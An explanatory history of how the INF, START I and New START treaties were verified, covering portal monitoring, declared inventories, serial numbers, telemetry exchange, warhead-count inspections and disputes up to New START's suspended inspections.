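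In Magna, Utah, Soviet inspectors watched a Hercules Corporation plant that until 1987 had made rocket motors for the American Pershing II missile. Between 400 and 500 vehicles still went in and out each week. Inspectors worked 24-hour shifts, patrolled about two miles of fence, and measured large cargo with a tape measure and a fixed rod. At first, they compared it with the dimensions of the Pershing II's first stage, which was 3.68 metres long and 1.02 metres in diameter. The hosts built the inspectors a housing complex with a swimming pool and a tennis court, and in their free time the inspectors spoke to local clubs.

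The United States no longer assembled any missile that resembled a banned one, so Soviet inspectors had much less to learn at Magna than American inspectors had at Votkinsk. Harahan explains that the United States offered the plant for reciprocity. Reciprocity also affected daily life, since a complaint about housing or equipment at one site soon came up at the other. The two governments continued portal monitoring at Votkinsk under START I.

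### The missile that looked like an SS-20

The United States particularly wanted inspectors at Votkinsk because the plant was still making the SS-25, a mobile missile of intercontinental range that the INF Treaty did not ban. Its first stage looked like an SS-20's, and the two missiles left the plant in similar canisters and railcars. The SS-25 had three stages rather than two, but its second stage, at 3.07 metres, was only 20 centimetres longer than the SS-20's. An inspector could not rule out that a closed canister held an SS-20.

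Opening eight canisters a year would deter large-scale cheating, but it was a weak check on a few missiles. If, hypothetically, the plant shipped 80 missiles in a year and one was an SS-20, eight random openings would have a 10 per cent chance of finding it. If ten were SS-20s, the chance of finding at least one would be about 67 per cent. The Americans therefore wanted to examine every missile with CargoScan, an X-ray machine that could measure the second stage as a cable pulled the railcar through.

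The treaty also used satellites to address the same problem. Up to six times a year, the United States could choose a Soviet base for road-mobile intercontinental missiles and ask for the missiles there to be displayed. Within six hours of the request, crews had to open the shelter roofs and move the missiles and their launchers into the open, where they had to stay until twelve hours after the request. The Soviet Union had the same right, but the United States had no such missiles in service.

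CargoScan was ready in January 1990, a month after the two governments agreed on detailed rules for its use. In late February, Soviet officials raised objections about radiation safety, the operating procedures and the storage of images on magnetic tape. The concern about tape was reasonable, because someone could later study a stored image for information about the SS-25 unrelated to the treaty. The Americans replied that the Soviet Union had already accepted the machine.

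On 1 March a railcar carrying a missile came out of the plant. The Soviet side would not let the Americans scan it, so both sides agreed to leave it in a building in the American compound, under constant watch. On 9 March, plant officials announced that they were taking the railcar away. Lieutenant Colonel Roy Peterson, the American commander, protested that the officials were denying the United States its rights. He asked for photographs and an open canister, and the Soviets opened the canister. Two more railcars left that day after inspectors had measured them by hand.

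James Baker, the secretary of state, complained to Shevardnadze, and both governments sent experts to Votkinsk. After five days there, they agreed on changes to the procedures that met the Soviet concerns without making the scanner less useful. The Americans were scanning railcars before the end of March.

The Krasnoyarsk dispute had taken more than six years. The dispute at Votkinsk was easier to settle because it was about how to inspect rather than whether someone had cheated, and the two sides had written rules and a machine whose settings they could change. Both governments also wanted START I, which they were still negotiating. The inspectors did not remove all doubt, since three missiles had left without an X-ray. But hiding an SS-20 in one of them would have been a considerable risk, because the Americans could demand to see inside.

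### Missiles in other countries

Many of the missiles were based on allies' territory. The Soviet Union wanted a treaty with more parties, mainly to make West Germany scrap its own Pershing IA missiles. The United States refused because, as Richter explains, it wanted to keep strategic questions under national control. Helmut Kohl, the West German chancellor, broke the deadlock in August 1987 by promising to dismantle his country's 72 missiles if the superpowers eliminated theirs.

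Soviet inspectors still needed permission to enter countries allied with the United States. In December 1987 the United States signed a separate agreement with Belgium, Britain, Italy, the Netherlands and West Germany, in which those countries agreed to admit them. The Soviet Union made similar arrangements with East Germany and Czechoslovakia. The INF Treaty recorded only that each superpower had assured the other of its allies' consent. Host countries could send representatives to accompany the inspectors, and neither side could use more than half of its yearly short-notice inspections in any one host country.

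This arrangement needed no international body, but it did not cover the missiles of the banned ranges owned by West Germany, East Germany, Czechoslovakia, Hungary and Bulgaria. Those countries or their successor states chose to destroy the missiles between 1991 and 2002, and INF inspectors did not verify the destruction. After the Soviet Union collapsed, Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine took over the inspections, and the portal monitoring continued without interruption.

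### How the United States detected the 9M729

The ban was permanent, but the right to inspect ended on 31 May 2001. After that, each side relied on its own intelligence and on the Special Verification Commission, the treaty's consultative body.

American officials noticed suspicious Russian activity by about 2008, according to press reports cited in the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*. They raised it with Russia in 2013 and in July 2014 publicly accused Russia of violating the treaty with a ground-launched cruise missile, which flies like a small pilotless aircraft. In late 2017 the United States published the missile's Russian name, 9M729.

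The treaty allowed a country to test a cruise missile intended for ships or aircraft from a fixed launcher on land, at any range. In November 2018 Daniel Coats, the director of national intelligence, said Russia had first fired the 9M729 from a fixed launcher to well over 500 kilometres, and then from a mobile launcher to less than 500. Each test could look legal by itself, but Coats said that together they gave Russia a mobile ground-launched missile of a banned range. He thought the tests were designed to disguise this.

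The argument depends on the two launchers having fired the same missile, and the United States did not publish its evidence that they had. It told Russia the coordinates of the tests, the names of the companies involved and the designation of the vehicle that carried the launcher. Russia at first denied that the missile existed. After the Americans named it, Russian officials said it was an improved version of a legal short-range weapon and had flown less than 480 kilometres in a test at its maximum range.

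Russia made its own accusations. The most important was that the Mk-41 launchers at an American missile-defence base in Romania could fire banned cruise missiles.

### Why the commission could not settle it

The commission met in November 2016 and December 2017 without progress. In January 2019, American and Russian diplomats met in Geneva. According to press reports, Russia offered to display the missile and demonstrate that it could not fly far enough to break the treaty, if the United States showed that the launchers in Romania could not fire banned missiles. The Americans refused and said Russia had to destroy the 9M729, its launchers and supporting equipment. Further talks in Beijing and Geneva also failed.

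Later that January, Russia displayed the missile's canister to journalists and foreign military attachés. It said that the 9M729 was slightly longer than an older, legal missile because it had a bigger warhead and guidance system. American and other NATO officials stayed away. They had reason to doubt the display's value, because visitors could learn almost nothing from a canister about the missile's range, which the treaty defined as the distance it could fly in its standard design before running out of fuel.

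The old inspection rights would probably not have settled the question either. They covered only listed sites, and inspectors examined missiles from the outside. The two sides would have needed something new, such as measuring the fuel tank and examining the engine, or sharing data from a full-range flight. The commission could adopt new measures only if both sides agreed. By 2019 Russia was offering a demonstration to prove its innocence, while the United States considered the violation proven and wanted to discuss only how Russia would correct it.

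American intelligence had detected the programme well before Russia put the missile into service, apparently in December 2016. The Obama administration had several years to change the Russian government's mind but failed. It was also hard to argue that the violation was militarily significant. James Mattis, the defence secretary, said in 2017 that it would not give Russia a "significant military advantage", though he warned that leaving it unanswered could erode other arms control agreements.

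Both governments had other reasons to want to leave the treaty. Since the mid-2000s Russia had complained that the treaty barred it from building missiles that neighbours such as China could build, and President Trump cited China's missiles when he announced in October 2018 that the United States would leave. The United States suspended its obligations on 2 February 2019 and withdrew on 2 August. Better inspection might have clarified the facts about the 9M729, but it would not have limited China's missiles.

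### Russian and American policy in 2025 and 2026

After the treaty ended, Russia said it would not deploy ground-launched missiles of these ranges unless the United States did so first. The Russian foreign ministry ended this moratorium on 4 August 2025. AgoraVox's *La Russie lève son moratoire sur les missiles* (2026), an article on a French citizen-journalism site, dates the announcement a year later. Arms Control Wonk's *How the INF Treaty died*, a collection of articles and podcasts, covers events up to the arrival in Belarus of the Oreshnik, a Russian ballistic missile that the treaty would have banned.

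Since its withdrawal, the United States has treated itself as free to build and deploy the missiles the treaty banned, and has concentrated on conventional ones. The day after the treaty ended, Mark Esper, the defence secretary, said he wanted them in Asia "sooner rather than later". The US Army sent Typhon, a mobile launcher that can fire Tomahawk cruise missiles, to the Philippines in 2024 and to Japan for an exercise in September 2025. Russia and the United States now have no agreed limit on these missiles and no right to inspect each other's.

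## START I: declared inventories, numbered missiles and shared flight-test data

START I was harder to verify than the INF Treaty's outright ban because it let each side keep up to 1,600 long-range missiles and bombers, and a photograph of a missile doesn't show whether it exceeds the limit. So the two governments had to agree on a list of what each owned and give each other several ways to check it.

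President George H. W. Bush and Gorbachev signed START I on 31 July 1991. The Soviet Union collapsed that December, and Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine took over its obligations under the treaty. The treaty was in force from December 1994 to 5 December 2009, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Strategic Arms Control After START* (2010).

### What the treaty counted

The treaty text from the U.S. Department of State gave each side seven years to come down to 1,600 deployed ICBMs, SLBMs and heavy bombers, carrying no more than 6,000 warheads. At most 4,900 of those warheads could be on missiles, and at most 1,100 on mobile ICBMs. The combined throw-weight of each side's deployed missiles could not exceed 3,600 tonnes. Interim ceilings after three and five years let each government check early whether the other was reducing on schedule.

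The figure of 6,000 depended partly on counting rules. The treaty gave each type of missile an agreed number of warheads, and every deployed missile of that type counted as having that number. The rules for bombers were looser. Each of the first 150 American bombers equipped for long-range nuclear cruise missiles counted as ten warheads, and each of the first 180 Soviet ones counted as eight. A bomber with other nuclear weapons counted as one warhead, however many bombs it could carry.

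A new type of missile was normally counted as carrying the largest number of re-entry vehicles with which its owner had tested it. The count included simulated releases, in which the missile carried out the steps for releasing a re-entry vehicle but did not release one. Otherwise a country could have practised ten releases with three re-entry vehicles on board and declared a missile with three warheads.

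Most new types also had a minimum warhead count, which was 40 per cent of the throw-weight divided by the weight of the lightest re-entry vehicle tested on the missile, rounded down. For a hypothetical missile with a throw-weight of 4,100 kilograms and a lightest re-entry vehicle of 200 kilograms, the formula gives (0.4 × 4,100) / 200 = 8.2, so the missile would count as carrying at least eight warheads even if its owner had never tested it with more than three. To apply this rule, the other side needed flight-test data to determine the throw-weight.

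The treaty also fixed when each weapon began to count. An ICBM counted once it left the factory. A silo counted when builders had finished the concrete or a year after digging began, whichever came first. A submarine's missile tubes counted when the submarine was first launched. Satellites could observe the digging and the launching, so it would have been hard to avoid counting a nearly finished weapon by calling it unfinished.

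### The declared inventory

The SALT II list gave weapon totals but not locations. START I came with a memorandum of understanding that listed weapons base by base, along with storage sites, repair and training facilities, test ranges and sites for destroying old weapons. It also gave the dimensions and other technical characteristics of each type of weapon.

The initial figures described both forces on 1 September 1990. Each government had to update them within 30 days after the treaty took effect, and then every six months. Between updates, it notified the other of changes, such as moving a missile between declared sites or closing a base. These messages went through the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, permanently linked offices in the two capitals, and the receiving office had to acknowledge each message within an hour.

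The U.S. State Department's *Annex J Other Requirements* specified that each side list locations to the nearest minute of latitude and longitude. A minute of latitude is about 1.85 kilometres, which was precise enough for a satellite analyst to find the site in a photograph but too coarse for aiming a missile at a silo. If two similar sites lay within a minute of each other, the owner normally added seconds, which narrow a position to about 30 metres, to tell them apart.

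Silos in a group were an exception, with coordinates still given only to the nearest minute. This protected little, because each side had probably used its own satellites to locate the other's silos exactly long before. It also didn't harm verification, because analysts could recognise a silo in a photograph without better coordinates.

Each side also supplied scale diagrams of the sites open to inspection. A diagram had to show every structure that held declared weapons, and every other structure with enough space and a wide enough entrance to hold one. The owner did not have to send a new diagram after every construction project, but an escort had to give inspectors an updated copy before they began work. The photographs of each type of weapon were in black and white, with a gauge marked in half-metres beside the weapon for scale. Inspectors could compare the weapon in front of them with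 the picture and the declared measurements. The coordinates and diagrams were kept from the public.

The list also made satellites more useful. Either side could name bases seven times a year and ask the other to display mobile launchers and bombers there in the open, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *START* (1991). The treaty repeated the SALT ban on concealment and extended it to test ranges, but it exempted both weather shelters and the kinds of cover already used at missile bases. American officials had spent several years defending such shelters in the Standing Consultative Commission.

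### Serial numbers for mobile missiles

Missiles in silos did not need serial numbers, because satellites could count the silos and each silo was presumed under the treaty to hold one missile. Mobile missiles were harder to count, as the SS-20 had been. The Congressional Research Service notes that the United States was unsure how many mobile ICBMs the Soviet Union had produced before the treaty took effect and feared that some might stay hidden.

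Every ICBM built for mobile launchers had to carry a unique identifier, which the U.S. State Department's *Annex 6 Procedures Relating to Unique Identifiers* defines as "a non-repeating alpha-numeric production number". The American MX sat in silos, but it needed one too because the United States had planned to put some on trains and the treaty classed it as a mobile type.

Each country numbered its own missiles, using its own technology. Missiles that existed when the treaty was signed had the number on the launch canister, the tube that a mobile missile travels in and is fired from. Missiles that left the factory in canisters after that date had one number on the canister and another on the first stage. The country had to declare which canister went with which stage and could not change the numbers afterwards.

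Inspectors usually read the number from the outside of the canister, at a spot an escort pointed out. If the original number was out of reach, the owner had to copy it onto a visible part of the surface. Inspectors could read the number on the first stage only if it was visible without opening the canister, or when crews took the missile out to destroy it.

The tag was not tamper-proof, since a government that made its own labels could put the same number on two missiles and declare only one. Inspectors would discover the fraud only if they found both missiles, or a first stage whose number did not match its canister. The government would also have to build the extra missile, and the rules about factories were meant to make that difficult.

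### One missile from factory to destruction

Once the treaty took effect, the Russian hosts at the Votkinsk plant told the American monitors at the gate the number of each new road-mobile missile before it left. Russia then sent the number to the United States in a formal notification. The treaty treated the missile's canister as containing a missile from the moment it left the plant until crews launched the missile or removed it for destruction, so Russia could not explain away an extra canister by saying that it was empty.

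When the missile moved on to a base, Russia reported the transfer. The base belonged to a deployment area of up to 125,000 square kilometres, roughly the size of Greece, but the missile and its launcher normally had to stay inside a restricted area of no more than five square kilometres. Each restricted area could hold no more than ten launchers, and its shelters could not have room for more launchers than the list assigned to it. A satellite analyst could count the shelters, and visiting inspectors could read the number on the canister and look for it on the list.

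Launchers could leave for routine movements, transfers to another base and large exercises called dispersals. After a dispersal, the other side could choose up to 40 per cent of the bases that had taken part and count the missiles there. The number of missiles at a base, plus any that had not yet returned, could not exceed the number on the list.

A test launch took the missile off the list, and crews then had to destroy the empty canister. If Russia scrapped the missile instead, it gave notice so that the United States could send inspectors. The *START I -- Article by Article Legal Analysis*, an American government commentary, explains that crews had to remove the re-entry vehicles before the inspectors arrived, and that the treaty did not otherwise restrict those vehicles. Inspectors could read both serial numbers and watch the missile's destruction, but Russia could keep the warhead. The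 rules were looser for silo-based missiles and SLBMs, and the owner could choose how to make them unusable.

American analysts could therefore keep accounts much like a warehouse's:

missiles now = missiles at the start + missiles built − missiles launched − missiles destroyed

Monitors at the gate counted the missiles built, satellites and radio receivers recorded the launches, and inspectors witnessed the destruction. If the next declaration did not match the total these records implied, somebody had made a mistake or lied. Only the opening figure had no comparable check, because no American had monitored the gate at Votkinsk before 1988. Inspectors could confirm that declared missiles existed, but not that Russia had declared them all. This mattered less over time because, as the Congressional Research Service pointed out in 2011, a missile hidden before the treaty took effect would by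 then have been old and probably poorly maintained.

### The chance of finding an unlisted missile

A made-up case shows how useful the serial numbers could be. Suppose that a base has 50 mobile missiles, that five of them carry numbers missing from the list, and that inspectors read ten numbers at random. The chance of finding at least one unlisted missile is

P = 1 − C(45, 10) / C(50, 10) ≈ 0.69

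Here C(50, 10) is the number of ways to choose ten missiles from 50, and C(45, 10) is the number of ways to choose all ten from the 45 on the list. The fraction is the chance of picking only listed missiles, about 31 per cent, so the chance of finding a violation is 69 per cent. Reading 20 numbers would raise it to 93 per cent. If only one missile were unlisted, the chance of finding it with ten readings would be 20 per cent.

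The selection has to be random. Inspectors who chose one of five restricted areas and read all ten numbers there would be certain to find a violation if the host had left one unlisted missile in each area, but would have only a 20 per cent chance if all five were in the same area. A cheat would also be unlikely to keep illegal missiles at a base that inspectors visit, and this method cannot find missiles in an undeclared warehouse because they are never part of the sample.

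One reliable sighting of a mobile missile in such a warehouse would still prove a violation, because every missile had to be at a declared site or on a permitted journey. A satellite photograph of a missile on a road would be weaker evidence, because it would not show the serial number and launchers could legally move around their deployment areas.

### Flight-test data

SALT II had banned coded telemetry only when the code impeded verification, and the two governments never agreed on when it did. START I required each side to broadcast all measurements taken on board during every flight test of an ICBM or SLBM. It banned encryption, jamming and narrow radio beams that a distant receiver could not pick up. It also banned encapsulation, which means recording the data on board and recovering it later. Both governments promised separately that they would stop encrypting and jamming starting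 120 days after signature, three years before the treaty took effect.

American officials had debated how much detail to demand. In November 1990 White House staff asked which features of Soviet signals the United States would want a treaty to specify. The National Reconnaissance Office's *Telemetry Parameter Definitions for START* (1990) recommended that the Soviet Union keep at least its existing practices on transmitter power and signal type. Those practices gave American satellites data that were "adequate but not robust". The paper also recommended an exchange of tapes.

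The treaty adopted that exchange. The testing side had to hand over tapes of everything the missile broadcast in flight, at first within 50 days of the test and later within 65. The other side could compare the tapes with the signals it had intercepted itself, so doctoring them would have been risky.

Recorded telemetry is a string of bits that is useless to anyone who does not know how the bits are arranged. The U.S. State Department's *Protocol on Telemetric Information Relating to the Treaty Between the United States* (2002) therefore required each side to explain its data format and any encoding of the signals from the missile itself. But each side had to identify only the measurements needed to work out how the missile accelerated, when its stages separated, and when it released re-entry vehicles. The other side received the remaining measurements without being told what they were, which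 limited how much the exchange revealed about matters outside the treaty.

The most useful item was probably the acceleration profile, a table of the missile's acceleration in each direction. It had to be accurate to better than a tenth of a metre per second squared, with at least five readings a second. Acceleration is thrust divided by mass, so an analyst who knows the thrust can calculate the mass the engine is pushing, then subtract the fuel and the empty stage to estimate the throw-weight.

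The same method helps to count re-entry vehicles. In an invented example, the loaded platform that carries them weighs 2,000 kilograms and its engine produces 5,000 newtons of thrust, so it accelerates at 2.5 metres per second squared. After it releases a 200-kilogram re-entry vehicle, the same thrust accelerates it at about 2.78 metres per second squared, a change large enough to appear in the profile. A practice release without a re-entry vehicle would leave the mass unchanged, but the platform's manoeuvres and the recorded commands could still reveal it. The *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol on Telemetric Information*, an American commentary published by the Federation of American Scientists, lists the profile's purposes as estimating throw-weight and counting real and simulated releases.

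The duty had limits, since each side decided what to measure and could supply an acceleration profile based on engineering estimates if it had measured nothing relevant. The American commentary described this as unlikely, presumably because engineers need the measurements as much as foreign analysts do.

Each side could also withhold some data on up to 11 flights a year. On those flights, encapsulation normally covered only measurements from a re-entry vehicle while hot gas around it blocked radio signals during its descent. Each side could encrypt data only for the front section after it had separated from the rest of the missile, and only on old types of missile and on two flights a year of one current type. Neither side could encrypt data about how the stages or the platform worked, which the other side needed to calculate throw-weight and count releases.

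The two countries also had to give each other machines to play the tapes, because their recording systems differed. The U.S. State Department's *Annex 1 Provision and Installation of Equipment Necessary for and Equipment Related* lists the equipment, including the cables. Russia supplied magnetic recorders, and the United States supplied a tape player, a Panasonic video recorder, a colour monitor and, as a gesture of goodwill, a telemetry receiver. Teams of up to 17 people could travel to install the equipment, and the supplier paid for it.

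### Twelve kinds of inspection and exhibition

START I largely kept the INF Treaty's notice periods. For an inspection at short notice, the host usually learned the site only after the team had landed. For the destruction of weapons, the closing of a site or an exhibition, it knew the place in advance. The American commentary in the Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol on Inspections and Continuous Monitoring Activities* describes the 12 types:

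| Type | Purpose | Timing and limits |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline data inspection | Check the opening inventory | 45 to 165 days after entry into force |
| Data update inspection | Check later versions of the inventory | From day 165; 15 a year, shared with suspect-site inspections |
| New facility inspection | Check a newly declared site | Within 60 days of notification |
| Suspect-site inspection | Look for secret assembly of mobile ICBMs at listed plants | From day 165; part of the same 15 |
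| Re-entry vehicle inspection | Check that a missile carries no more than its agreed number of warheads | From day 165; 10 a year |
| Post-dispersal inspection | Account for mobile missiles after an exercise | Up to 40 per cent of the bases involved |
| Conversion or elimination inspection | Confirm that the owner followed the rules | From day 45 |
| Close-out inspection | Confirm that a site has closed | Within 60 days of notification |
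| Formerly declared facility inspection | Check that a closed site has stayed closed | From day 165; 3 a year |
| Technical characteristics exhibition | Measure an example of each type of missile and mobile launcher | By day 45, then for new types |
| Distinguishability exhibition | Show how bombers and cruise missiles of different kinds differ | By day 45, then for new types |
| Baseline exhibition | Confirm that training, former and non-nuclear bombers met the conversion rules | Mostly 45 to 165 days after entry into force |

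At the exhibitions, each side learned what the other's weapons looked like, and its inspectors later used that knowledge. During a data inspection, they checked the declared items. They also confirmed that the site held no others, as the U.S. State Department's *Annex 1 Procedures for the Inspection of Covered Objects, Containers, Launch Canisters* provided.

"Suspect site" inspections covered only an agreed list of sites, so inspectors could not demand entry to other buildings they found suspicious. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START* puts the list at three sites for each side.

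Continuous monitoring was separate from the 12 types of inspection. The United States could keep monitors at Votkinsk, where they already lived under the INF Treaty, and at Pavlograd in Ukraine, which assembled the SS-24 missile. The Soviet Union could monitor a plant at Promontory, Utah, that made the first stage of the MX. With narrow exceptions, the treaty also barred factories from shipping finished first-stage motors for mobile missiles separately, so a government could not easily move them to a secret workshop for final assembly.

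The negotiators also foresaw that a plant might send out a mobile missile and declare that it was for a silo, which would exempt it from the limits on stored mobile missiles. If a government planned to make silo missiles of similar size at a monitored plant, it had to give 180 days' notice and agree on extra checks. The issue soon arose in practice, because Votkinsk built both silo and mobile versions of a new missile, known in the West as the SS-27.

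Each side proposed up to 400 inspectors and 300 monitors, with details such as dates of birth, so that the other could investigate them. The FBI did this for the United States. A government could reject a proposed inspector only if that person had a criminal conviction, was under indictment in its territory or had once been expelled. It could reject a proposed monitor for any reason. The American commentary described monitors as a greater espionage risk because they lived in the host country and moved around more freely.

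### How the joint commission settled a dispute about covers

The Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission did for START I what the Standing Consultative Commission had done for SALT. It could also change the treaty's technical procedures without a formal amendment, as long as the changes did not affect the parties' substantive rights. A U.S. Department of Defense list includes 55 numbered agreements, on subjects such as the aircraft that inspectors could use and how to weigh a missile. One extended the deadline for telemetry tapes from 50 days to 65.

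The commission also used coordinated statements, in which each party declared the same understanding. One from 2007 concerned the SS-25, a missile that counted as carrying one warhead. During a re-entry vehicle inspection, Russian crews put a cover over the front of the missile to hide the warhead's shape, and American inspectors then had 15 minutes to examine it. A cover that was too large could also hide additional warheads.

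In February 2006 Russia demonstrated a cover to American inspectors at the Vypolzovo missile base. The two sides measured it and signed a report. It was 229 centimetres long when assembled, and its rear ring was 132 centimetres across on the outside and 87 on the inside. The U.S. Department of Defense's *JCIC Coordinated Plenary Statement on Reentry Vehicle Inspections of SS-25 ICBMs* (2007) sets out how inspectors could make sure that crews used an equivalent cover on an operational missile:

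1. Russian escorts threaded a cable through the rear part of the cover so that nobody could take it apart, and American inspectors sealed the ends.
2. The inspectors measured the cover twice. The averages had to be within 5 per cent of the measurements from the demonstration.
3. The escorts tied a cord to the rear part, and the inspectors sealed that too. The ends had to stay visible during the 15-minute examination, to show that nobody had switched the part.
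4. After the examination, the inspectors checked all three seals.

If everything matched, the inspectors wrote that they had "indirectly confirmed" the number of warheads. They had established that the cover was about the same size as the one in the demonstration and inferred how much could fit under it, without seeing a warhead. The new arrangement would become permanent only after inspectors had tried it on a missile and the United States had had 30 days to raise any problem that the team could not resolve on site.

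Russia had similar doubts about American covers. According to another U.S. Department of Defense record, the United States demonstrated a measuring device at its Kings Bay submarine base in February 2005. During later inspections of Trident II missiles, the measurement had to be within three centimetres of a reference figure.

The coordinated statement came more than a year after the demonstration at Vypolzovo, although the only issue was the size of a cover. But each government kept its warhead design secret, and the other gained a better check on the warhead count. If inspectors could not rule out additional warheads on one type of missile, they could not confirm the warhead total for all missiles of that type.

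### Disputes still open in 2009

Some disputes were still unresolved when the treaty expired. In its 2005 compliance report, quoted by The Washington Times (2010), the State Department complained that American inspectors had been unable to confirm that some missiles kept to their warhead limits. It also complained that Russia had failed to account properly for road-mobile ICBMs, refused to let inspectors measure missile canisters and withheld some test data.

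The next report came out in July 2010, while the Senate was considering New START. It concluded that Russia had kept to the treaty's central limits for all 15 years, but that several issues raised in the commission were still unresolved when the treaty expired, according to *Russia Complied With START, State Dept. Says* (Collina and Crail, 2010). The public version did not describe them. According to The Moscow Times (2010), Rose Gottemoeller, the State Department official responsible for verification, said the two sides had agreed to keep the details confidential. She called the remaining disputes minor and technical, and said the most important disputes, about the movement of SS-27 launchers and re-entry vehicle inspections, had been resolved.

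Russia published its own list of complaints on 7 August. It objected that the United States had converted five ICBM silos at Vandenberg Air Force Base to hold missile-defence interceptors. It also argued that the United States had not shown that B-1 bombers converted to conventional weapons could never carry nuclear weapons again. American officials had answered in the commission that every deployed B-1 was open to inspection, and they considered the matter closed. The Hindu also reports a complaint that the United States had withheld telemetry from some Trident II launches by claiming that the missiles belonged to Britain, which was not a party to the treaty.

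Both lists had a political purpose. Gottemoeller had led the American negotiators for New START and needed the Senate to approve it, so she had a reason to present the old treaty's record favourably. Russia was answering an American report that criticised its compliance with several other agreements. Christopher Ford, a former State Department official who criticised both documents, called the Russian one "quite a rambling mess" in *Russia Takes a Swing at Compliance Analysis* (2010).

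Gottemoeller also said that neither side had ever accused the other of violating START, which is hard to reconcile with the Russian list, whose official English title begins "The Facts of Violation by the United States". Her broader claim is more convincing. The known disputes were mostly about inspection procedures and the conversion of particular weapons, and the public record contains no charge that either side secretly built a force above the limits. At least one Russian objection influenced the next treaty, since New START prohibited further conversion of ICBM silos to hold interceptors.

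## New START: a lighter system, its suspension and its expiry

American inspectors left Votkinsk in early December 2009, just before START I expired, and for more than a year neither country could inspect the other's missiles. The two governments signed New START on 8 April 2010, and it took effect on 5 February 2011. From February 2018, each side could have no more than 700 deployed ICBMs, SLBMs and heavy bombers, with no more than 1,550 warheads between them. A third limit of 800 covered all launchers and heavy bombers, deployed or not.

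### What changed from START I

| | START I | New START |
|---|---|---|
| Warheads on a missile | An agreed number for each type | The actual number on each deployed missile |
| Serial numbers | ICBMs of mobile types | Every ICBM, SLBM and heavy bomber |
| Flight-test data | Almost every flight | Up to five launches a year |
| Missiles leaving Votkinsk | American monitors at the gate | 48 hours' notice from Russia |
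| Short-notice inspections | 28 a year | 18 a year |
| Inspections after mobile-missile exercises | Yes | No |

START I's counting rules had come to badly overstate the number of warheads the United States deployed. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists, the country had more than 5,900 warheads under those rules in July 2009, when the Pentagon put the number actually deployed below 2,200. New START counted the warheads actually deployed on missiles, but counted each bomber as one warhead.

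This change removed most of the need for telemetry. Negotiators no longer had to know how many warheads a missile had carried in tests, and New START did not limit throw-weight. Russia also thought the old exchange was unfair, because it was testing new missiles while the United States only occasionally tested old ones. Robert Gates, the American defence secretary, said the United States did not need telemetry to verify the treaty. The two sides kept a small exchange to build confidence. For 2012 it covered one launch by each country, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Land and Sea Exchange*.

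The monitors at Votkinsk were a bigger loss. The Bush administration had left them out of a proposal it made in November 2008, and Russia rebuffed later American efforts to bring them back. Russia had withdrawn its own monitors from Utah years earlier, when the United States stopped making motors for the MX, so only Russia would have hosted monitors. According to the Congressional Research Service, Russia was building six or seven missiles a year, compared with dozens in the 1980s, which made a secret stockpile less likely. Under New START, Russia had to announce a solid-fuel missile 48 hours before it left the plant, so that American satellites could look for it. This was a weaker check than monitors at the gate, who could also catch unannounced missiles.

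Serial numbers made up for some of this, but inspectors at a missile base could not check every deployed missile against the list. The *Annex on Inspection Activities to the Protocol to the Treaty* let them read the numbers only on missiles in storage or maintenance and on the one deployed missile they had picked for a warhead count.

Supporters of the treaty argued that 18 inspections were as good as 28. *New START and Verification* (2011), from the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, reports that Admiral Mike Mullen, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said there would be almost twice as many inspections per site as before. START I allowed 28 inspections for about 70 sites, or 0.4 per site, and New START allowed 18 for 35 sites, or about 0.5. Mullen's figure is correct only if each of the ten inspections at operational bases counts as two, because each combined two kinds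 of START I inspection. Inspectors did collect both sets of information, but in one surprise visit instead of two.

Gates told the Senate that Russia could not gain a militarily significant advantage by cheating, because of the verification system and because American forces could survive an attack and adapt. The United States could also respond by loading reserve warheads onto its own missiles, so it could tolerate more undetected cheating than in the 1980s.

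### Counting the warheads on one missile

The inspections at operational bases were called Type One. At an ICBM base, the visit went as follows:

1. The inspecting government gave at least 32 hours' notice of its team's arrival. The team had no more than ten inspectors.
2. Within four hours of landing, the team leader named the base. If fewer than half of the base's deployed missiles were there, the team could choose another base or go home without using up an inspection.
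3. Within an hour of learning which base it was, the host had to restrict movements out of it, the opening of silo doors and any work on re-entry vehicles.
4. The host took the team to the base within 24 hours. An escort handed over a written list giving the number of re-entry vehicles on each deployed missile.
5. The team chose one missile from the list. It could also choose one launcher that the host had declared empty.
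6. The inspectors examined the covers that the host planned to use. Before showing them the front of the missile, crews put a separate cover on each re-entry vehicle, and could also cover the platform that held them.
7. The inspectors counted the covered re-entry vehicles and compared the total with the list. They could take as long as they needed.

The host therefore had to commit to a warhead count for every missile before it knew which one the inspectors would open. The covers also improved on START I, which let the host shield the whole front end as long as inspectors could see that the missile carried no more than the agreed maximum. Under New START, each warhead had its own cover, which hid its shape but let inspectors count the warheads.

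Ten counts a year could not establish the size of the Russian force, but they made false declarations risky. Ivan Oelrich of the Federation of American Scientists considered a case in which Russia had put extra warheads on 10 per cent of its missiles. Ten random inspections would have about a two-in-three chance of finding at least one of them (1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65). If Russia had overloaded 20 per cent, the chance would be about 90 per cent. The method is much worse at finding small violations. If Russia had overloaded 1 per cent, the chance would be only about 10 per cent, and less if the team spent some of its ten visits on bomber bases.

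By 1 February 2023 the two countries had carried out 328 inspections, exchanged 25,449 notifications and held 19 meetings of the treaty's Bilateral Consultative Commission, according to State Department totals quoted in *The United States Accuses Russia of Not Complying with New START Treaty* (2023). All the inspections took place before the end of March 2020. The treaty allowed the two countries a combined maximum of 36 inspections a year, or 324 over nine years, so both governments used almost all the inspections available to them.

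### How the inspections stopped

In March 2020 the United States and Russia agreed to pause inspections because of the COVID-19 pandemic. In February 2021 they extended the treaty by five years, the most it allowed, but inspections did not resume. The United States ended its part in the pause in June 2022, and on 8 August it told Russia it intended to carry out an inspection.

Within a day Russia had exempted all its sites from inspection. The treaty allowed temporary exemptions in exceptional circumstances, such as a natural disaster at a base. Russia argued that inspections would be one-sided because American visa and travel restrictions kept its inspectors out of the United States. The United States replied that the exemption was for specific problems at specific sites and that nothing prevented Russian inspectors from coming. The commission was supposed to discuss the problem in Cairo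 in late November, but Russia called off the meeting shortly beforehand, citing bad relations.

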